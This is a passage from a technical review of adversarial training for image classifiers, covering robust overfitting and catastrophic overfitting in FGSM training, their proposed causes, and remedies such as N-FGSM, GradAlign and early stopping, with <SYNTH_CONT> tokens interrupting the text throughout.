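|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. On ImageNet, results varied by nearly nine points across those epochs, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

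Robust overfitting is gradual, unlike the abrupt collapse of FGSM training, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero. FGSM training can suffer from either problem, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single framework to treat both.

The remedy that takes the least compute is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a ResNet-18. The chosen checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, only 0.2 points below the checkpoint that did best on that set.

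Early stopping also changed how newer methods compared with plain PGD training. TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers considered a substantial improvement over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point and tested with the same architecture and attack, reached 57.7%. The comparison between 56.6% and 57.7% is fair, but both figures are slightly inflated because the checkpoints were chosen on the test set.

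Other common remedies for overfitting did no better on the ResNet-18. Cutout hides a patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Semi-supervised training adds 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier labelled.

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ₂ penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
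| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Semi-supervised | 59.8% | 52.9% |

By the end of training, none of these changes beat the 53.1% accuracy from early stopping. Extra images raised the peak considerably, but accuracy then fluctuated so much between epochs that early stopping was still needed to benefit from them. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline smoother but did not prevent it, and they lowered the peak. Wider networks were more robust at both their best and final checkpoints, but the gap between those checkpoints persisted at every width.

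### What causes robust overfitting?

A shortage of data is part of the answer. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises theoretical work in which robust learning needs far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even for simple data. The benefit of extra images is consistent with this. But a shortage of data does not explain why a network that is already fairly robust loses some of that robustness with further training.

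Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute the loss to features that several classes share. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for instance, so a wheel feature raises the score of the wrong class as well as the right one, and cross-entropy with a single correct label penalises this. The feature is still useful early in training. Later, when the training loss is already small, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that belong to only one class.

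Suppose a network gives a car image a score of 5 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 0 for the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, and a wheel feature supplies 2 of the points for each vehicle. The loss is 0.099. If the network drops the wheel feature and gets all 5 points from a car-only feature, the truck score falls to 0 and the loss falls to 0.059. If an attack then erases the car-only feature, the first network still scores car and truck at 2, above the other eight classes, while the second scores all ten classes at 0.

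To test the idea, Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to the score of the true class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions within each class, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of classes, and added up the positive values. A high total means that the network uses many of the same features for different classes. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, the total rose until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108, then fell as the network overfitted. The best checkpoint also had a higher total than the overfitted one across several datasets, architectures and types of perturbation budget.

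The account also fits the effect of soft labels, which spread some probability over related classes. In knowledge distillation, a trained "teacher" network supplies these labels. When Wei and colleagues used distillation, feature sharing differed little between the best and last checkpoints, and robust overfitting was milder.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Feature sharing and robust accuracy fall together, but either could cause the other, or memorisation, which Wei and colleagues include in their account, could cause both. Distillation changes the whole training target, so it does not isolate the effect of shared features. The paper's heat maps for the overfitted network highlight a car's roof but not its wheels. However, the images were chosen because only the earlier checkpoint classified them correctly under attack. A theorem supports the mechanism, but only in a synthetic model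 built with separate shared and class-specific features.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts more weight on memorisation. It tracks test images that a network classified correctly under attack when its robustness peaked, but not at the end of training. The final network still classified the clean versions correctly, so it had kept the features needed to recognise them and lost only the margin that protected them. The paper attributes this to the network memorising noise in the training images, which an attacker can then exploit. The shrinking margin was observed, but memorisation is an interpretation of its cause, and a loss of shared features could produce the same pattern. For now, the evidence for early stopping is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why it works.

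### What multi-step training still lacks

PGD training does not guarantee robustness. Mądry and colleagues only conjectured that a network which resists PGD will resist other gradient-based attacks. Their MNIST network's accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40-step PGD and 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network too. Proving robustness requires separate certification methods, which Rice and colleagues note do not always scale to large convolutional networks.

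PGD training also reduces clean accuracy. The wide CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unmodified images after PGD training, compared with 4.8% after ordinary training. Even with early stopping, the gain in robustness therefore has to be weighed against more errors in everyday use.

The protection also does not extend reliably beyond the budget used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once the change to each pixel slightly exceeded 0.3, perhaps because its learned thresholds suited exactly that value. Mądry and colleagues also attacked it under an ℓ₂ budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. PGD found no adversarial examples even at a length of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to alter the digit itself. An attack that used only the predicted class, without gradients, showed that the network was much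 more fragile than the PGD result suggested, though still more robust than an ordinary one. The thresholds had probably masked the gradient, so PGD can be a misleading test even for a network trained on PGD examples.

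## Why does robustness collapse suddenly during FGSM training?

FGSM training often works at first. A network can become steadily harder to fool, even with PGD, for twenty epochs or more and then lose all of this robustness within a single epoch. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

When robustness collapses, accuracy under PGD falls to near zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy on PGD test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while its accuracy on FGSM test images rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a log of FGSM accuracy alone would have shown a sudden improvement.

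The name "catastrophic overfitting" can mislead, because the network overfits to one attack rather than to its training images. In a collapse, PGD accuracy drops to zero on the training images too. Robust overfitting is overfitting in the usual sense, where a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones.

Preventing the collapse does not prevent robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty to the loss that prevented the collapse for up to 200 epochs, but training for more than 30 epochs still slightly lowered robustness on test images.

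PGD needs enough steps to reveal a collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during a collapse, while ten-step PGD defeated the network. Three such steps can move a pixel at most 6/255 from its starting value.

### The runs that failed

Wong and colleagues met the collapse while looking for a version of FGSM training that resists PGD. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with a budget of 8/255, then tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Two versions failed completely, averaged over three runs each:

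| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The failure did not show in clean accuracy. A version with a random start and a step size of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 85.32%, almost the same as the failed model's, but kept 44.01% accuracy under PGD.

Both failed versions change almost every value by exactly 8/255. Plain FGSM does this with its single step. A step of 16/255 is twice the budget, so from any starting value it reaches or passes the edge of the allowed range, and clipping brings it back to −8/255 or +8/255. Wong and colleagues suspected that this lack of variety caused the collapse, because the network could learn to be robust only to changes of exactly that size. In line with this, when they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations tended to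 stop between zero and the limit, whereas on a robust network they gathered near the limit.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the variety explanation by removing the variety from PGD training. They ran ten-step PGD as usual, then set every entry of the final perturbation to −8/255 or +8/255. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for unmodified PGD training. Training only on changes of the maximum size therefore doesn't make robustness collapse if the attack uses several gradients to choose their signs, which is strong evidence against the variety explanation.

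Whether a run collapses also depends on the budget, the learning-rate schedule, the number of epochs and chance. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training did about as well as other methods for budgets up to 6/255 and collapsed above that. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, but at larger budgets. The effect of chance was clear when Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks on R+FGSM, which takes a random step before its gradient step. Over ten seeds, accuracy under PGD averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36.06 percentage points.

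### The loss bends within the budget

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + u, y) )

Each entry of u is a random number between −ε and +ε, and the average is over images and random draws. The measure is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. With two input values, for example, the gradients (3, 1) and (1, −3) have a cosine of 0. Their first entries have the same sign and their second entries have opposite signs, so a single step based on one gradient is no better than a guess at the point where the other was computed.

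In the ResNet-18 that collapsed at epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and the cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single step had raised the loss almost as much as many steps. The gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues found in fully trained networks can therefore appear abruptly during FGSM training that had been working well.

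FGSM works early in training because a new network is close to linear around each image, and curvature develops only as the network trains. Before training, with random weights, the ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that the alignment of a randomly initialised network with one convolutional layer is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches.

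"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" shows how robustness can collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained at a perturbation size of 10/255. It collapsed in the same way as the ResNet. One of its filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse.

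The filter makes the loss nonlinear through the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. On clean images, the filter's output was negative at most positions, so those positions contributed nothing to the gradient. A little noise made nearly half the outputs positive. Suppose 4 of 100 equally weighted outputs are positive for the clean image, and noise makes 46 more positive. In a network with only this filter, the cosine between the clean and noisy gradients is then 4/√(4 × 50), or about 0.28. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

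They also argued that longer perturbations make a collapse more likely, since a linear approximation becomes less accurate with distance. A random start followed by a step of 10/255 gives perturbations with about the same Euclidean length as plain FGSM with a step of 7/255, and the two methods produced equally robust networks. But length cannot be the whole cause, because a later method, N-FGSM, avoids the collapse with larger perturbations (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022, *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*).

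The evidence for curvature is stronger, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion intervened on it. They added a penalty for misaligned gradients, which prevented the collapse in their experiments. However, all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs with this penalty collapsed at 16/255.

### Weaker perturbations that do more damage

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) examined the images between a clean image and its FGSM version. In a collapsed network, the full FGSM step often left the prediction correct, while a shorter step in the same direction made it wrong. They call this decision boundary distortion.

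For example, let k be the fraction of the FGSM step taken, and suppose the true class's score leads the next-best score by 1 − 6k + 6k². The lead is 1 at both the clean image and the full step, so the network classifies both correctly. At half the step, the lead is −0.5 and the prediction is wrong. An attack that takes steps of a quarter of the budget finds an error on its first step, because the lead at k = 0.25 is already −0.125. The gradient at the clean image gives a useful direction here, but the full FGSM step goes past the misclassified region.

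Kim and colleagues measured distortion among images that the network classifies correctly both without an attack and after the full FGSM step. They defined it as the share of these images that the network misclassifies at one or more of 100 points between the original image and the full-step example. They tracked it through 200 epochs of FGSM training with a random start and a step of 10/255. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, the same epoch that accuracy under seven-step PGD dropped. It disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness returned. After about epoch 72, distortion came back and the network never regained its robustness. Two-step PGD training and TRADES showed no distortion at any point.

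Two other measurements are consistent with this explanation. After the collapse, PGD perturbations became smaller on average, as Wong and colleagues had also observed, and the squared length of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows the same kind of distorted boundary in another FGSM-trained network.

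Kim and colleagues concluded that robustness collapses because the FGSM step has a fixed size, not because its direction is wrong. The claim about step size is well supported, but the claim about direction conflicts with the measurements of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who found that the FGSM and PGD directions became nearly unrelated. Errors along the FGSM line show that a shorter step would have fooled the model on those images, but not that the line was the best direction to search.

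The temporary recovery in this run also shows that a collapsed network can regain robustness. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a method that restores robustness by switching temporarily to PGD training, but notes that the method does not explain why this works.

### Do tiny gradients cause it?

Golgooni and colleagues, who proposed the ZeroGrad training method in 2021, attribute the collapse to very small entries in the input gradient. FGSM still moves the corresponding pixels by the full budget, but a slight change in the weights can flip the sign of a tiny entry, so the perturbation of those pixels is close to arbitrary. ZeroGrad sets the smallest entries to zero before taking the step, which leaves those pixels unchanged.

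ZeroGrad was stable in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255, although Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe it as only moving the collapse to larger budgets. Its success is weak evidence for the explanation, because leaving pixels unchanged also shortens the perturbation. If ZeroGrad removed a quarter of the entries, the perturbation's Euclidean length would fall to √0.75, or about 87%, of its original value. Reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 shortens it by almost the same amount, to 87.5%, while treating large and small gradients alike.

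*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports a result that seems to point the other way. When networks were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 grouped by the length of each image's gradient, those trained on the long-gradient subsets collapsed first as the step size grew. This result concerns the length of the whole gradient, while the other finding concerns small entries within it, so the two do not directly contradict each other. But images with small gradients overall seem less dangerous than images with large ones, so "tiny gradients cause the collapse" is too simple.

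### Features that reveal the class

A curved loss explains why FGSM stops working, but not why training produces the curvature. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the reason in the data. Instead of observing collapses, they set out to cause them, by adding an artificial pattern to every CIFAR-10 image:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Each class y has its own pattern v(y), a coarse arrangement of +1 and −1 values, and β sets its strength. The pattern identifies the class perfectly, so an ordinary network could classify images from the pattern alone.

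The researchers trained networks with plain FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, where the original images cause no collapse. The result depended on the strength of the pattern:

| Pattern strength | What happened |
|---|---|
| Far below ε | About the same robustness as on the original images |
| Close to ε | Collapse to zero robust accuracy |
| Far above ε | High robustness, from the pattern alone |

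With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, an attack can weaken the pattern from 8/255 to 2/255 but cannot erase it. The remaining pattern is faint enough that similar light and dark areas in the photograph can hide it. A robust classifier therefore has to use both the pattern and the content of the photograph.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which information each network used by giving it images with the pattern of their own class, with no pattern, and with the pattern of another class. An ordinarily trained network relied entirely on the pattern and failed on images without it. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the rest of the image. The FGSM-trained network also used both until its robustness collapsed at about epoch 8, after which it relied on the pattern alone, like the ordinarily trained network.

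They also measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. It rose steeply in the first epochs under both FGSM and PGD training, so the initial increase is not specific to FGSM. It then levelled off under PGD training, but under FGSM training it jumped when robustness collapsed and ended about 100 times higher than under PGD.

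One explanation is that combining easy features with harder, more robust ones requires a more curved loss. On this account, once the loss is curved enough to make FGSM attacks ineffective, the training objective no longer rewards the robust features, so the network returns to the easy ones and its robustness collapses.

A control experiment supports the first step. The researchers removed from each photograph everything that overlapped with the patterns, then added the patterns as before. When a pattern was stronger than the budget, it was now enough on its own for robust classification, so the network didn't have to combine it with anything else. Curvature stayed low, and no combination of β and ε they tried caused a collapse.

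This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed one thing and the collapse appeared or disappeared. It shows that class-revealing features *can* cause a collapse, but not that they do so in ordinary photographs, where the evidence is less direct. Curvature followed the same course on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Removing the fine detail from those images prevented the collapse at 8/255, raising accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 47.0%, but did not help at 16/255.

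The artificial patterns also caused a collapse that was harder to detect. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack succeeded. Near-zero PGD accuracy is therefore the usual sign of a collapse, but a collapse can happen without it.

### A backdoor made by the attack

Zhao and colleagues describe the FGSM perturbation in a collapsed network as a weak backdoor trigger. On this view, the attack itself adds the pattern that reveals the class, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added by hand. The network processes the image and the trigger along partly separate paths, which would explain why it still recognises clean images.

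Their main test was to discourage such a trigger during training. They kept a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and added a loss term that favored perturbations different from their class average. With a random start, a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the term raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at the end of training from 0.00% to 33.99%. It also prevented collapses on CIFAR-100 and with a second network.

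Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but the experiment alone can't establish that. Many changes to the loss prevent a collapse, and this one could work by altering the curvature. The term as printed also should have no effect on the weight update, because it depends on the weights only through the sign of the gradient, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. The code presumably uses a smoother quantity.

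They also found that perturbations for images of the same class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, which seems hard to reconcile with a shared trigger. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues likewise found that FGSM perturbations stopped resembling the class patterns after a collapse and became fine-grained noise. That noise could still contain a faint trigger, but neither group isolated one and showed that adding it to a clean image changes the prediction.

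Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks had outlier weights, whose sizes were far from their layer's average. Penalizing such outliers kept all three runs stable at 16/255. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images could also rescue a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to return once FGSM training resumed.

### What happens to the weights

Most training logs record robustness once per epoch, which is too coarse to show how a collapse unfolds. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their exponential moving average. The network collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in each of three seeds. These are the measurements for the current weights at two consecutive checkpoints:

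| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Checkpoints taken every 25 batches showed that the steep part of the fall lasted 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

The cosine between the two attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell. The gradient at the clean image therefore became unreliable before the network lost its robustness, which fits the curvature account. Images that the network had classified by a narrow margin tended to fail first, and 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one.

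Pan then tested how much of this shows up in the training loss. For 12 pairs of checkpoints, half of them from before the collapse, he measured the loss and the robustness along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, computing a new training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on every line and was no lower at the collapsed end. For the pairs from after the collapse, PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value along the line. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not push them back.

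The 7.5% figure may make the loss look flatter than it is. The training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which in its standard form gives the true class a target probability of 0.64 and the other nine 0.04 each. With these targets, the loss cannot fall below about 1.44, while a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If Pan's measurements include label smoothing, a band of 7.5% either side of 1.9 covers about a third of the range between these values. The contrast with robustness would remain but be less extreme.

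Pan's paper is a single-author preprint based on a few seeds, and he notes that adding measurements during training changes which seeds lead to collapse. Another group needs to replicate the detailed timing he reports.

### Which accounts conflict?

Several of these accounts describe the same event at different levels, and all of them could be true of one network. Gradient alignment and boundary distortion describe how the loss varies as the image changes. Pan tracked the weights that produce this change, and both Pan's data and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's show a near-zero cosine between attack directions. The injected-features account proposes a cause for the curvature, and the backdoor account describes which information the network uses in an FGSM image once the attack has stopped working.

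Researchers disagree about what moves the weights. Pan argues that random variation between minibatches moves them in a direction where the loss is flat. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the training objective moves them towards easier features as soon as FGSM allows it. Pan's mathematical argument for the moving average assumes that the drift has no persistent direction, but he concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where he measured the collapse. In that case, the moving average eventually drifts too. This favours the second explanation, at least for plain FGSM training, as does the rise in clean accuracy from 73% to 80%.

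The accounts also differ on where the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small number of outlying weights form most of the harmful path, much like the single overgrown filter in the four-filter network. Pan found a more diffuse change. When he restored the earlier weights of the layers that had changed most, PGD accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The two studies used different budgets and starting points, so both could be right about their own networks. Zhao and colleagues show that suppressing outliers prevents a collapse, but not that removing them from a collapsed network would restore its robustness.

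## Which changes prevent the collapse, and how well do they work?

Several changes keep one-step training from collapsing, although researchers still disagree about why it collapses. Most of them alter one part of this update:

δ = Clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ₀, y)) )

Here δ₀ is the perturbation at which the attack computes its gradient, α is the step size, and Clip keeps every entry between −ε and +ε. Plain FGSM sets δ₀ = 0 and α = ε. Some remedies change δ₀ or α or drop the clipping, while others add a penalty to the loss.

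### A random start with a longer step

In 2020, Wong and colleagues made FGSM-trained models resist PGD by drawing each entry of the starting perturbation δ₀ uniformly from −ε to +ε and setting the step size α to 1.25ε. At ε = 8/255, the step of 10/255 moves 62.5% of the pixels to the limit of ±ε and leaves the rest at least 2/255 from their clean values. Each entry of the final perturbation therefore has the same sign as the gradient, but its size varies.

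The table compares this version with other methods, using the same network and test attack as in the failed CIFAR-10 runs. All the runs used the same techniques for fast training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| "Free", 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
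| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This holds if the baseline is the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test attack. The PGD run by Wong and colleagues is a much better comparison, and it was 4.6 points more robust than their best FGSM run. It also took 5.7 times as long, partly because it seems to have run for about 40 epochs instead of 30.

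Most of the reported speed-up came from changes other than replacing PGD with FGSM. Reaching 45% robust accuracy took about 80 hours with the original PGD code and 6.3 minutes with the new FGSM training. But PGD training also reached 45% in 17.5 minutes when it used the same network, 16-bit arithmetic for part of the computation, and a learning rate that rose steadily to a peak and then fell back to zero. Switching from PGD to FGSM therefore made training about 2.8 times faster, while the other changes made it more than 280 times faster.

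Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks with a perturbation budget of 0.3, one using FGSM and the other using PGD. They then used an exact solver to compute robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, which was 96.8% for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. The solver does not rely on gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain the FGSM result.

### Where the random start fails

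FGSM training with a random start can still collapse if it runs long enough. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs at 8/255. Plain FGSM training collapsed at around epoch 30, and the random-start version collapsed at around epoch 180. The 30-epoch runs of 2020 were too short to show the second collapse.

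Larger perturbation budgets also bring the collapse back, even with a random start. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues found that the limit depends on the dataset and the network. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and collapsed at 10/255, while a wider network collapsed at 8/255. The paper's text gives 8/255 as the failure point for CIFAR-10, which matches the result for the wider network but not the ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 collapsed at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and at 6/255 on SVHN. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is therefore close to the point where the random start stops preventing the collapse.

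### Stronger noise without clipping

De Jorge and colleagues kept the random start but treated it as data augmentation, separate from the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, adds strong noise to the image and then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image:

x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

Each entry of η is a random number between −k and +k, with k = 2ε and α = ε by default. The method does not clip the result to within ε of the clean image. With ε = 8/255, a training image can therefore differ from the original by up to 24/255 in a pixel, although attacks at test time can change each pixel by at most 8/255.

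Clipping would undo much of the attack. Suppose the noise brightens a pixel by 12/255 and the FGSM step brightens it by another 8/255. The total change is 20/255, which clipping reduces to 8/255. Clipping the noise alone would also give 8/255, so the gradient step has no effect on this pixel. In experiments by de Jorge and colleagues, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the drop was larger with stronger noise.

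The noise has to be large enough for the step size. At ε = 8/255, training without noise collapsed even with a longer step. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. The longer steps that raised robust accuracy also lowered clean accuracy, so the default step size remains α = ε.

With the default settings, N-FGSM reached 48.12% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two points more than the random start, with the same number of gradient computations. It also remained stable at 16/255, where it reached 27.67%. Ten-step PGD training was still better, with 51.33% at 8/255 and 32.22% at 16/255. Preventing the collapse therefore did not close the gap to multi-step training, which was 3.21 points at 8/255 and 4.55 points at 16/255.

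N-FGSM does not prevent robust overfitting either. In a longer run, its best checkpoint had 48.48% robust accuracy and its final one had 36.56%, so early stopping is still useful even when the collapse has been prevented.

It is less clear why noise helps. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss. Their plots of the loss around a test image support this, but don't show how the noise produces the smoothness. Noise does not help by shortening the perturbation, because N-FGSM perturbations have a root-mean-square size of 12.2/255 per pixel, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM and 7.1/255 for FGSM with a random start.

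### Straightening the loss

GradAlign, the penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, acts on the curvature directly. It adds a term to the training loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + u, y) ) ]

The cosine is the gradient alignment for one image and one random perturbation u, so the penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

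Reducing this term requires computing how the input gradients change with the weights. This means backpropagating through a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues measured 48.14% robust accuracy for GradAlign on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nearly the same as for N-FGSM.

GradAlign also needs more tuning. The recommended λ of 0.2 did not prevent a collapse when training ran longer, so de Jorge and colleagues raised it to 0.632. On SVHN, they could not find a setting that worked well for a wide network at budgets of 6/255 and above. At each setting, some or all runs produced a network that gave nearly the same answer for every image.

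### Changing which pixels move, and how far

ZeroGrad leaves the loss alone and removes the smallest entries of the input gradient, g, before taking the sign:

g̃ᵢ = gᵢ if |gᵢ| ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

The attack then uses sign(g̃) in place of sign(g). The user sets the threshold t by choosing what share of the entries to remove, and the best share varies with the budget and dataset. With suitable settings, ZeroGrad avoided the collapse in all the tests by de Jorge and colleagues, but it was less accurate than N-FGSM at large budgets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it kept 13.06% accuracy under PGD, less than half that of N-FGSM.

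Kim and colleagues traced the collapse to the fixed size of the FGSM step. Their method tries several points along the FGSM direction and shortens the step to a suitable size for each image. De Jorge and colleagues compared it with a much simpler rule that multiplies the perturbation by random numbers between 0 and 1. The random rule prevented the collapse at every budget they tried and gave higher robust accuracy than Kim and colleagues' search. Varying the perturbation size therefore seems to help, but there is little evidence that the search adds anything.

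### Reusing earlier perturbations

An attack can also start from a perturbation that it computed earlier. "Free" training does this at every update:

δ ← Clip( δ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) ), θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

The perturbation δ carries over even when a new minibatch arrives.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the non-zero start made free training robust, since there was no obvious reason for a perturbation from one minibatch to suit the different images in the next. They tested this by starting FGSM from the previous minibatch's perturbation, without repeating any minibatch. The network reached 42.37% accuracy under PGD, compared with zero when FGSM started at the clean image and 44.01% when it started at a random point. The previous perturbation thus worked slightly less well than random noise, which supports their suspicion.

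FGSM-PGI, from 2022, carries over information about the attack instead of starting from noise. It builds the starting perturbation from gradients that it has accumulated during training:

δ = Clip( δ_prior + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ_prior, y)) )

FGSM-PGI also penalises differences between the network's predictions at the starting point and at the finished adversarial example. Its main drawback is memory use. Pan and Yao measured 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM. A related method, FGSM-UAP, also needs only 4.6 GB. It starts from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that raises the loss on many images.

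### Penalising inconsistent predictions

A collapsed network gives very different answers to images that lie close together. Consistency penalties discourage this during training. For example, Xie and colleagues, who recorded the collapse at epoch 180, added the term

λ · ‖z(x_FGSM) − z(x_PGD)‖₂

where z(x) is the list of class scores for an image, and the two inputs are FGSM and PGD versions of the same image. They ran three PGD steps on just one image in each minibatch, so the term adds few gradient computations. Training took 30 minutes and gave about 46% accuracy against 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, without a collapse.

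NuAT compares clean and adversarial images across the whole minibatch. In the form that Pan later adapted, the penalty is

(γ / B) · ‖Z_clean − Z_adv‖_*

Each row of Z_clean and Z_adv holds the class scores for one of the B images. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how large the matrix is along each of its independent directions.

The nuclear norm depends on whether the differences point the same way. With two images and two classes, it is √2 (about 1.41) if both rows of the difference are (1, 0), and 2 if the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of squares is 2 in both cases, so a squared penalty would be the same. This example shows that, for a given sum of squares, the nuclear norm is smaller when the differences are concentrated in a few directions, contrary to Pan's description of the term as penalising such differences.

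LIET, from 2025, targets label leaking by trying to remove information about the true label during training. This approach fits the explanations in which the attack itself reveals the class.

### Stopping before the collapse

The simplest remedy is to watch for the collapse and keep the weights from before it. Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped training when it dropped suddenly. With this early stopping, plain FGSM training finished with 38.86% accuracy under PGD, and training with a random start and a step of 16/255 finished with 40.38%. Both ended at 0.00% without it.

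Both figures are well below the 46.06% of the best random-start run, and clean accuracy was only about 71%, probably because training stopped too soon. Judging by its duration, the plain FGSM run ended at about epoch 19 of 30, when the learning rate was still around 70% of its peak. Early stopping is a good safeguard for any of these methods, but it is a poor substitute for a method that can finish training without collapsing.

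### The remedies on equal terms

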